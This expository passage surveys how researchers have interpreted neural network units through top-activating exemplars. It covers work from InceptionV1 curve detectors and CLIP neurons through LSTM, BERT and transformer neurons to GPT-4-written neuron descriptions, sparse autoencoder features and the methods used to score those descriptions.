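While this dispute went on, a group known for its Circuits articles tried to settle it for one family of units in InceptionV1, a network it wanted to reverse-engineer. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether units are meaningful at all, and that not every unit is. The group picked curves because almost everyone accepts that some units detect edges, curves are only slightly more complex, and artificial curves are easy to draw.

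The group sampled images from the whole range of a unit's activations, including the negative values that the network later sets to zero, rather than printing only the top images.

| Activation before negative values become zero | What the images typically show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the unit's computed image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly tilted |
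| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation |

The order of the rows supports the label better than the top row alone could. A polysemantic unit might have shown curves in the top row and something unrelated in the second, where this unit has curves with defects. The last row shows that curves facing the wrong way suppress the unit, which a list of top-activating exemplars can't show.

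Photographs rarely contain clean curves, and nobody has labelled their radius or orientation. The group therefore drew its own curves, a method it credits to visual neuroscience, especially experiments on curve-detecting cells. It varied orientation and radius systematically and recorded the responses, as Hubel and Wiesel had done with slits at different angles. Some plain drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour made little difference. Angles activated the units less than curves did, and rounding the corner step by step strengthened the response, which suggests that the units don't respond to orientation alone.

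The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar weakness in whole networks in the second half of their 2013 paper, where tiny changes to a photograph made AlexNet classify it as an ostrich. The description "responds to curves of this orientation" is therefore true of most such curves, but nobody can predict the exceptions.

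The weights supplied evidence that does not depend on any choice of images. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the connections between layers to work out how the network computes its curve units, then built an artificial version that works the same way. If the exemplars had misled them about what the units detect, a reconstruction designed to detect curves should have failed.

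The group expected to spend a week on about ten units, but the work took months. It reports that it understood the basics of these units at first glance, from computed images and exemplars. The long investigation confirmed that quick reading, which is encouraging, but the group had chosen the family partly because it looked clear. Exemplars also corrected a misreading in the next layer, where one unit seemed to be a curve detector with odd secondary responses until its top images showed the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

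To explain units without a clear label, later researchers took up the idea that meaning can lie in directions, but they looked for learned directions rather than random ones. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret contribute to interpretable features.

### What these researchers said they owed to neuroscience

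Several of these researchers named neuroscience as a model, which Girshick's and Zeiler's groups had not done. The 2014 scene study says that Tanaka's method of simplifying an effective image helped inspire its own. The study removed segments from photographs until the network no longer recognized the scene, and found that the bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms. Bau and colleagues call their three-step procedure "reminiscent" of how neuroscientists study similar questions in biological neurons. Leavitt and Morcos describe measuring selectivity as "imported from neuroscience" and cite Adrian, Hubel and Wiesel, and Barlow.

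These acknowledgements cover ways of measuring and testing. Leavitt and Morcos refer to methods that describe a unit's activity over classes or feature values, which they treat separately from displaying its top images. None of the three traces the ranked display of images back to recordings from cells.

Barrett and colleagues come closest to doing so. In their review, they describe receptive field analysis as the standard way to study single cells and say it has recently become standard for artificial networks too, citing Zeiler and Fergus among the examples. They note that researchers often use "receptive field" to mean the preferred stimulus. In that sense, which is not Hartline's, a unit's exemplars are an estimate of its receptive field. The review shows how two DeepMind researchers and a computational neuroscientist saw the resemblance in 2018, but it is not evidence of what Zeiler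 and Fergus had in mind five years earlier.

The most prominent comparison with the brain came in 2021, from a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes a unit that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and likens it to the Halle Berry cell of 2005. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* adds that the researchers found no exact Jennifer Aniston unit, but did find a unit for the series *Friends* that responds to her. The Aniston cell had also fired at her co-star, so the best label for that cell may also be the programme.

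The contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) help show how the comparison with brain cells arose. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit in its top-ranked images. Nick Cammarata connected it to the brain cells, and this comparison became the framing of the whole article. The article thus drew an interpretation of the exemplars from neuroscience. OpenAI traces the practice of ranking images to nearly a decade of work on image networks.

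Cammarata also labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how likely each kind of image was at each level of activation, and found that some units respond differently at medium and strong activations. A label that accurately describes such a unit's top images would be wrong for its medium activations.

Feucht doubts the analogy with the Halle Berry cell. CLIP has to connect pictures with words to do its task, so it is less surprising that some of its units respond to both. Gabriel Kreiman, who helped find the original cells, has also since questioned that line of work. The CLIP researchers found a limit to reading units one at a time. The model could often identify personal photographs as coming from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the model stores the information as a direction or in some more complex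 form, in which case no unit's exemplars would reveal it.

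## Top-activating text and the first language-model neuron viewers, 2015 to 2022

Other researchers had been ranking text for about five years when the CLIP study of 2021 ranked photographs. A language-model unit has an activation at every character, word or token, so an exemplar is a single position in a text, shown with some of the surrounding words.

Exemplars are harder to interpret in text than in images. For a convolutional unit, an outline on the photograph marks everything that could have affected the activation. In a left-to-right language model, the activation at a word can depend on any earlier word within the model's reach, but not on later ones, so the reader has to guess which of the earlier words matter. If a unit's activation peaks at "the" in "I love the colours you chose", the unit might respond to "the", to "love the", to praise, or to the style of a particular kind of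 website.

Researchers also had fewer alternatives to ranking text by activation. Activation maximization changes an image's pixels slightly to increase a unit's activation, but words can't be changed gradually into other words, and attempts to adapt the method to language models mostly failed.

### Colouring whole passages

The first well-known pictures of units in a language model did not involve ranking. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of the Linux operating system. A recurrent network reads one character at a time and carries a memory forward. In the type they mainly studied, the LSTM, each memory unit updates its value c at step t by

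c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t g_t,

where g_t is a new candidate value and the network sets f_t and i_t between 0 and 1. If f_t is close to 1 and i_t close to 0, the unit keeps its old value.

Karpathy and colleagues printed whole passages and coloured each character by one unit's value, from red for −1 to blue for +1. One unit switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the network could not learn directly from connections longer than 100 characters during training. Other units tracked comments in code, the condition after an "if", or the depth of indentation.

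The top exemplars would have misrepresented the unit that tracked line length. Its value starts high on each new line and falls slowly with every character until the line ends. All of its highest values are at the start of a line, so a reader would probably have called it a "new line" detector. But the decline is the useful part, because lines in Karpathy and colleagues' copy of *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, and a network that tracks the distance can predict the next break. The LSTM did predict breaks better than a model that used only the last 20 characters. This fits the idea that the network uses the unit, although the researchers did not test it by changing the unit's value.

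A coloured passage also shows the characters that leave a unit inactive, so the reader can check whether the quotation unit misses a quotation (coverage) or switches on outside one (exclusivity). But a passage is a very small probe set, and these were selected examples of interpretable units. They were enough to support the main claim that such units exist in networks trained on real text. *LSTMVis*, a 2016 tool for exploring the internal states of recurrent networks, soon made this kind of inspection interactive.

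### Top K contexts

The practice of ranking inputs by activation came to text from image research. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, named their method "top K contexts" after the "top K images" of the 2014 study of scene networks. They ran captions through a network word by word, stored each unit's activation at every word, and sorted the words by activation. They also stated an assumption that most such work leaves unstated, that "high activation values indicate importance".

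The network had two halves that received the same captions. One half predicted the next word, and the other predicted the features of the photograph the caption described. One unit in the word-predicting half had the top contexts "other cars driving", "engine car traveling" and "watches cars racing", each with a vehicle followed by a verb of movement. The top contexts of one unit in the image-predicting half were about household electronics.

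Kádár and colleagues cut these contexts to three words, so their length doesn't show how many earlier words affect a unit's activation. One unit in the image-predicting half responded moderately to a food and strongly to a second food that came with it. In a caption with broccoli on a plate with potatoes, its activation rose at "broccoli", fell over the next two words, rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". A reader who saw only "plate with potatoes" would have labelled the unit "food". Kádár and colleagues needed five-word contexts and a plot of the activation at every word to find the pattern.

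For their main comparison between the two halves, they didn't rely on top contexts at all. They divided each unit's activations into 20 bins of equal size and calculated the mutual information between the bin A and the context C:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log [ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ].

This measures how much information a unit's activation gives about the context, using all the bins, including the middle ones. They calculated it once with C as the words and once with C as the words' grammatical roles. The word-predicting half had a clearly larger advantage for grammatical roles, as they had expected.

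### The sentiment unit

The best-known unit from this period was found in a different way, with the help of a classifier. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the units' values whether a review was positive or negative, with a penalty that discouraged it from using many units. One unit stood out when they inspected how much each contributed to the classifier's judgments.

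They plotted a histogram of this unit's final value for IMDB film reviews. It has two peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews, with little overlap. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

A list of top-activating exemplars would have shown only one of the two peaks. A reader might have called the unit "enthusiasm" without learning that its opposite extreme signals complaints rather than neutral text.

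Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects the text the network generates. With the unit fixed at one extreme, the network generated positive reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the other extreme it generated complaints. The control was imperfect, because some negative reviews also contained positive sentences. Together with the histogram, this result is much stronger evidence than a set of exemplars, but it comes entirely from reviews, so it doesn't show whether "sentiment" describes what the unit does with a novel or a news report.

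### Twenty-five prefixes per unit

Most language models since about 2018 have been transformers, which process all the words of a text in parallel and combine information from different positions. About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated what the units in these layers do. As in Lehky and Sejnowski's network, each unit i has incoming weights, which determine what activates it, and outgoing weights, v_i, which determine what it adds to the layer's output. They call the incoming weights the unit's key and the outgoing weights its value.

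They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. It has 4,096 such units in each layer, 65,536 in all, and they sampled ten per layer.

1. Split the training text into sentences, and each sentence into all its prefixes. "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
2. Record the unit's activation at the end of each prefix.
3. Keep the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.
4. Have a graduate student in language processing describe every pattern that occurs in at least three of them, and mark which prefixes contain it.

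The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 units, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them were about meaning, such as prefixes about television programmes.

Geva and colleagues printed all 25 prefixes for one unit, which shows how much the interpretation depends on the reader. The student who annotated them marked 21 as ending in "press" and four as related to the news media, with some overlap, and left three unexplained. The "press" prefixes include references to players pressing buttons, press conferences and a wrestling move, so the unit seems to respond to the word rather than to one of its meanings. But 11 of the 25 also mention games, gaming or players, and two of those do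 not end in "press". The student recorded no pattern for this. It may be a coincidence or part of what activates the unit, and the only way to find out is to change the text.

They did run one test of that kind, on 1,600 units. They removed the first, the last or a random token from each unit's top 50 examples and measured how the activation changed. The end of the text mattered more than the beginning, though removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers. The test is like covering part of a photograph. It shows roughly where the relevant words are, but not what they have in common.

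Geva and colleagues also examined the outgoing weights, which exemplars do not show. They converted each v_i into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top-ranked word with the word that followed the unit's top exemplar. The two almost never matched up to layer 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some units in the upper layers therefore seem to respond to a pattern and promote the word that tends to follow it.

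The same study gives reason not to generalize from the 25 prefixes. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, so an average unit must be active on at least a tenth of all prefixes. The training text has over 100 million tokens, so an average unit's 25 exemplars are drawn from roughly ten million or more activating prefixes. Also, in at least 68% of cases, the word a layer predicted most strongly was not the top prediction of any single unit in it.

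Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern in three prefixes would be unlikely in randomly drawn sentences, but they did not have anyone label random sentences to check.

### One unit with three meanings

Four months later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) at Google published that control and reported a more serious problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions at once. Its final layer produces 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence. They treated each number as a unit, so a unit has one activation per sentence. Their 624,712 sentences came from four probe sets: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

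The top sentences for unit 221 had a clear theme in each of the three probe sets described, but the theme was different in each set.

| Probe set | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | They describe a historical event and begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

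Anyone who used only the Quora questions would have been confident in the label "song titles", and nothing in the list would have suggested a problem.

To find out how common this is, they showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether at least three shared a pattern. Two people judged each set, knowing which probe set it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
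|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

At least one person found a pattern in half of the random sets, so the threshold of three that Geva and colleagues used is weak evidence by itself. Their results do not depend entirely on that threshold, since 21 prefixes ending in "press" are not a coincidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that random directions produced patterns as often as units did, as Szegedy's group had suspected for images in 2013. Units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four probe sets.

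They propose three causes. One is that the probe sets barely overlap. Even a simple classifier could usually identify which set a sentence came from using BERT's numbers, so each set contains only some of the things a unit might respond to. Another is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often close neighbours and share a theme whether or not the direction represents it. The measurements support this only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top sentences' average resemblance to a set of neighbours was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are tiny.

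The third cause is the reader. The most generous of the six annotators found 1.6 patterns per set, and the strictest found 0.56.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many units. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. The most atypical 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of top-ten places, though the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions.

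Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets. Merging the data sets would not help, because the sentences that activate the unit most could all come from one of them. When they compared a unit's top ten sentences in two data sets, the ranges of activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one set activated the unit more than any of the ten from the other, so a merged top ten would have come entirely from one set.

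The study shows that a clear theme in one probe set does not establish what a unit means. It does not refute the weaker claim that unit 221 responds to questions about songs, because those questions activated it more than nearly all the others from Quora. The study also found evidence that BERT's units carry some consistent information, though this only became visible across the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each probe set into five equal groups by activation and checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words in single sets, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% in all four sets at once, where chance would produce almost none. Many of the words in these pairs were very common, such as "can" and "is".

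The result also does not transfer directly to the units that Geva and colleagues studied. In a feed-forward layer, the network applies a nonlinear step to each unit separately, which encourages meanings to line up with individual units. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers that a transformer passes from one layer to the next. These undergo no such step, so there is less reason to expect a single one of them to mean more than a random mixture. Neither study shows whether feed-forward units would have beaten random directions in the same test.

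### Two minutes per unit

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used exemplars to compare two designs of language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted feed-forward units that respond to one thing each. They replaced the usual nonlinear step with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers receiving most of the total. Strongly active units therefore suppress weakly active ones. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1), a pattern spread evenly over four units, shrinks to a quarter of its size. The hope was that the network would learn to give each important pattern a unit of its own.

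Three of the researchers judged 660 units from models with 1 to 64 layers, without knowing which design a unit came from. For each unit, they saw about 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, with the activations shaded in red, and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of units that passed rose from about 35% with the usual design to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five units with 60 of each kind tested, which could easily be chance.

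The three judges applied somewhat different standards. For the usual design, one passed about 20% of the units and the other two about 40%. In conversations afterwards, the stricter judge seemed less willing to ignore small activations.

Those small activations mattered to performance. With SoLU alone, the models performed like ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding an extra LayerNorm step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. LayerNorm also enlarges patterns that SoLU has just shrunk. The judges saw the activations before this rescaling, but the rest of the network receives them after it.

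To see what this concealed, Elhage and colleagues collected examples from a range of activation levels. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. After the rescaling, many more of the weakly activating examples had nothing to do with either word. The sorting was informal, and the sorter knew which examples were which, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to dismiss. They suspected that the network was also encoding other patterns in the small activations.

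They later added a note to the article saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a unit that responds to one thing when strongly active would usually respond to the same thing at lower activations too. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. This criticism of exemplars is more specific than the BERT study's. Once researchers choose a design because its top examples look good, those examples no longer indicate how good the rest are.

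Elhage and colleagues also acknowledged that their test did not measure coverage, because the judges saw text that contained the pattern but did not activate the unit only when it happened to appear within a snippet.

In the one-layer model they could check a label without exemplars, because each unit affects the next word directly. One unit's exemplars contained base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of random-looking letters and digits. Its outgoing weights raised the probability of odd mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. Those weights do not depend on the probe set, so their agreement with the exemplars is good evidence for the label. This check is harder in deeper models, since later layers can transform a unit's output.

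### Lists for every unit

Until then, readers had mostly seen the units that researchers chose to print. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the SoLU study, made the lists public through Neuroscope, a website with a page for every feed-forward unit in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, that activate the unit most. Readers could now look up units at random, including ones that made no sense.

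One unit in a one-layer SoLU model activates on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs. The marked word alone reveals very little, so a label has to specify how much of the surrounding text is needed to activate the unit. Someone could test this by replacing "love" with "hate", or moving the phrase into a news report, and measuring the activation again. A companion tool let visitors measure activations on their own text.

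Later viewers made such tests part of the main page. The post *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* says that top-activating examples "can be misleading" and gives this as the reason for letting users run new text through a feature. By 2026 Neuronpedia covered more than 50 million features and other directions, and visitors could search them by description or by entering text to see what it activates. Running new text helps users check exclusivity and coverage, but only to the extent that they think of the right counterexamples.

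Another response was to show examples from more of the activation range. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analysed examples from the full spectrum of activations, which the note on the SoLU article describes as a more principled approach. The paper also used sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons and was accompanied by a browser for them.

Other researchers start from a label instead of a unit. In sparse probing, as Feucht and Bau describe it, a researcher takes texts labelled for some property, such as being in German, and looks for the single neuron that best separates them from the rest. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents a viewer built on a similar principle for a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The viewer scores every neuron against every labelled concept by mutual information over all the samples.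 It then compares the scores with those from shuffled labels, which provides a chance baseline that early exemplar lists lacked. In tests on hospital emergency records, fewer than 1% of the neurons had a significant link to a specific diagnosis or group of diagnoses. A viewer of this kind can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled.

All of these tools still required someone to read the examples. At two minutes per unit, the 65,536 units in Geva and colleagues' fairly small model would take one person about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to read the examples and write a description for every neuron in GPT-2.

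## Exemplars as input to automated descriptions, 2023 to 2026

Nick Cammarata, who had labelled more than 1,500 images by hand for the CLIP study, came up with the idea of having GPT-4 read the ranked lists instead of a person. In the contribution notes of the resulting paper, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI credit Cammarata with effectively starting the project and William Saunders with the method for scoring the descriptions.

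### One model describes, another predicts

Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400 each). Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in detail in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
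2. Pick the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give the description, without any activations, to another copy of GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token of some new excerpts. Bills and colleagues call this step simulation.
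5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the description's score.

If a_t is the actual activation at token t, s_t is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)² ).

Network Dissection had scored labels automatically, but only labels from a fixed set. The main advance was simulation, which scores a free-form description by how well it predicts activations in text that the description's writer never saw. A description that merely sounds plausible therefore gets a low score.

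The team also based its use of exemplars on a measurement, whereas many earlier studies had followed convention. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from strongly activating excerpts than from random ones.

The exact activations mattered less. Lee and colleagues gave the describing model plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which shortened the prompt by more than half. This format raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

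### Top excerpts and random ones

The score depends heavily on which new excerpts the simulating model receives. Bills and colleagues usually used five more excerpts from the top of the ranking and five chosen at random. In the invented example below, the description is "years", and the simulating model predicts 10 for every year and 0 for everything else. Each pair gives the actual activation, then the predicted one.

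| Sample of ten tokens | Actual and predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half from top excerpts, half random | 1987 (10, 10); 2014 (9, 10); a telephone number (3, 0); a football score (2, 0); six other words (0, 0) | 0.96 |
| All random | 1995 (6, 10); 2003 (0, 10); a telephone number (3, 0); a football score (3, 0); a price (2, 0); five other words (0, 0) | 0.41 |

The unit and the description are the same in both rows. In the mixed sample, the two strong activations account for most of the variation, so the errors on the telephone number and the football score matter little. The random sample contains weaker activations and a year that the unit fails to activate on.

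Random excerpts are the fairer test, but they need a large sample. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored each unit on only 640 tokens. A random sample of that size will usually contain no strong activation, so they preferred the mixture. When they scored with random excerpts alone, the scores were significantly lower, as Bills and colleagues had also found.

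Even with the mixture, most neurons scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Huang and colleagues report that only about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting".

Bills and colleagues raised the average score in layer 10 to 0.718 by describing directions in the layer's activation space instead of individual neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions made from its description, and repeated both steps. The result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the network uses them, because the procedure fits each direction to its description.

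A more direct test was available. It replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's own predictions change. If D is the average change, then

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(the neuron's average activation).

A score of 1 means that the substitute works as well as the real neuron, and 0 means that it works no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable stand-in for this score and mostly used the correlation, which takes much less computation.

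### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that five random excerpts will include one that does. The mistake will not show up in the top excerpts either, because they all contain "2000".

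Huang and colleagues therefore built test sentences from the descriptions. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, to test whether the neuron responds whenever the description says it should. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description, to find activations that the description leaves out.

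In the test, one neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not to 2003. It also activated in a sentence about revamping a website, which the description does not explain. Both kinds of error were common across the 300 neurons. Descriptions that GPT-4 had scored higher did no better on this test. However, all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation to show and weakens this result as evidence against the score.

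They also used their swapping test, which gives neurons the activations they have for a different input, to check whether the descriptions identify neurons the model uses. They swapped a growing share of neurons on tasks such as naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. The activations therefore contained useful information about what the model relies on, but the descriptions mostly failed to convey it.

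Vague wording was part of the problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" predicts a response to lasagne.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adds that simulation favours broad descriptions. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" covers every activation but also predicts many that do not happen. In their later comparison of scoring methods, Oikarinen and colleagues found that ordinary correlation passes basic sanity checks, but correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs fails them. These checks test whether a score changes when the labels are drastically altered.

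### Sparse autoencoder features

Low scores may also mean that a neuron is polysemantic and has no short description. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units in the same layer. Let x be the layer's list of activations at one token. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the autoencoder computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and c usually has more entries than x. Training adjusts M and b to minimize

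‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ c_i,

so that x̂ reproduces x closely while most entries of c stay at zero. Each entry of c is the activation of one feature, and researchers can rank texts by it exactly as they would for a neuron.

Cunningham and colleagues scored these features using Bills and colleagues' method. In the early layers of a small model, the features scored far higher than random directions or directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Scores varied widely between features, and the first five in one layer, where the order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Single entries in the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer scored no better than random directions, which fits what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

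For a few features, they examined more than the score. One feature responded mostly to apostrophes when strongly active and to other punctuation when weakly active. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s", as in "let's". The label "apostrophes" would still have been too broad, because the feature did not activate on apostrophes in words such as "don't", which activated a different feature.

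When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. The features therefore missed some of the information in that layer, and even correct descriptions of all of them would have been incomplete.

### What the viewers show

The browser that Bricken and colleagues published with *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023 lists a feature's strongest examples first, then samples from lower activation ranges. Anthropic had learned from its SoLU models that a neuron's strongest examples can share one meaning while its weaker activations mix several. A reader can form a first guess from the top examples and use the lower samples to check whether it still holds at weaker activations.

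Anthropic kept this layout in its 2025 circuit-tracing work, which uses graphs to show how features influence one another while a model answers a prompt. Labels matter more in these graphs because the explanation of a single answer can depend on a chain of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore suppressed or strengthened features in the graph and checked whether the output changed as the labels implied.

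Neuronpedia, the public viewer, offers several ways to generate a label. One, *oai_token-act-pair*, is a version of the method from 2023. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, attempts to replicate the descriptions in Anthropic's circuit-tracing work. It gives the describing model the most strongly activating tokens, 24 tokens of text around each one, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

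The output tokens a feature promotes can clarify its meaning when its exemplars are ambiguous. For one feature on Neuronpedia, the top-activating tokens include the fragments "wydd", "pen" and "fry", which are hard to interpret alone. The surrounding texts mention Welsh, Gaelic and Breton, and the promoted tokens include "Cym", "Gael" and "Ireland". The texts and the promoted tokens could have pointed to different labels, but both support one about Celtic languages.

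A describing model will produce a description even when the top texts have no clear pattern. The top texts for one feature of the model Gemma 4, also on Neuronpedia, are about medical research, a zip archive, shooting as a sport and a person's name. The describing model's notes suggest that the texts share introductory tokens and whatever commonly follows them, which would fit almost any text. The people who judged sets of sentences for Bolukbasi and colleagues could answer that they saw no pattern, and a describing model should have the same option.

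Scoring has moved further away from top-activating exemplars than labelling has. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that large models could have hundreds of millions of features, too many to score by simulating activations at every token. It introduced fuzzing, a test that takes less compute, in which a model reads a text with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the description fits them. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* draws its activating texts from different parts of the activation range. In texts that do not activate the feature, it highlights the same proportion of tokens at random, so the amount of highlighting does not reveal which texts activate the feature.

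Some researchers now use the whole range of activations to write the description as well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts texts into bins by a feature's highest activation in each text and adds a bin of texts in which the feature is inactive. A language model receives samples from every bin and writes a description of at most 20 words. In a separate prompt, the model uses the description to guess which bin each text in a set came from, and the score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. Having samples from every bin means the describing model can detect that a feature responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, as the human readers of *Curve Detectors* could.

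In some newer autoencoders, the lower end of the activation range contains less noise because each feature outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that in one layer of Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. So the weaker examples in a viewer are real activations that a label should account for.

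Human checks have changed in the same direction. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue that existing crowdsourced studies are unreliable because they typically show raters only the highest-activating inputs. Their own study used 180 inputs per neuron and three raters, at about $2.20 per description. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000, so people can only check samples.

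Sampling lower activations still does not help if the probe set lacks the right counterexample. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) classified one feature as a response to words, although its top examples naturally suggest the label "reasoning". Those examples show a model planning an answer about online courses and subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation, but the feature activated just as strongly on plain descriptions of objects, data layouts and artwork that used the same technical vocabulary.

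### Similar scores without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more basic control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, had a language model describe the features, and scored the descriptions with an open-source pipeline. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers across several model sizes and layers.

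Even a random network gives each token its own list of numbers, with similar lists for the same token in similar contexts, so it preserves structure that comes from the text. An autoencoder can turn that regularity into a feature that activates on "Tuesday", and "Tuesday" will be an accurate description of the feature.

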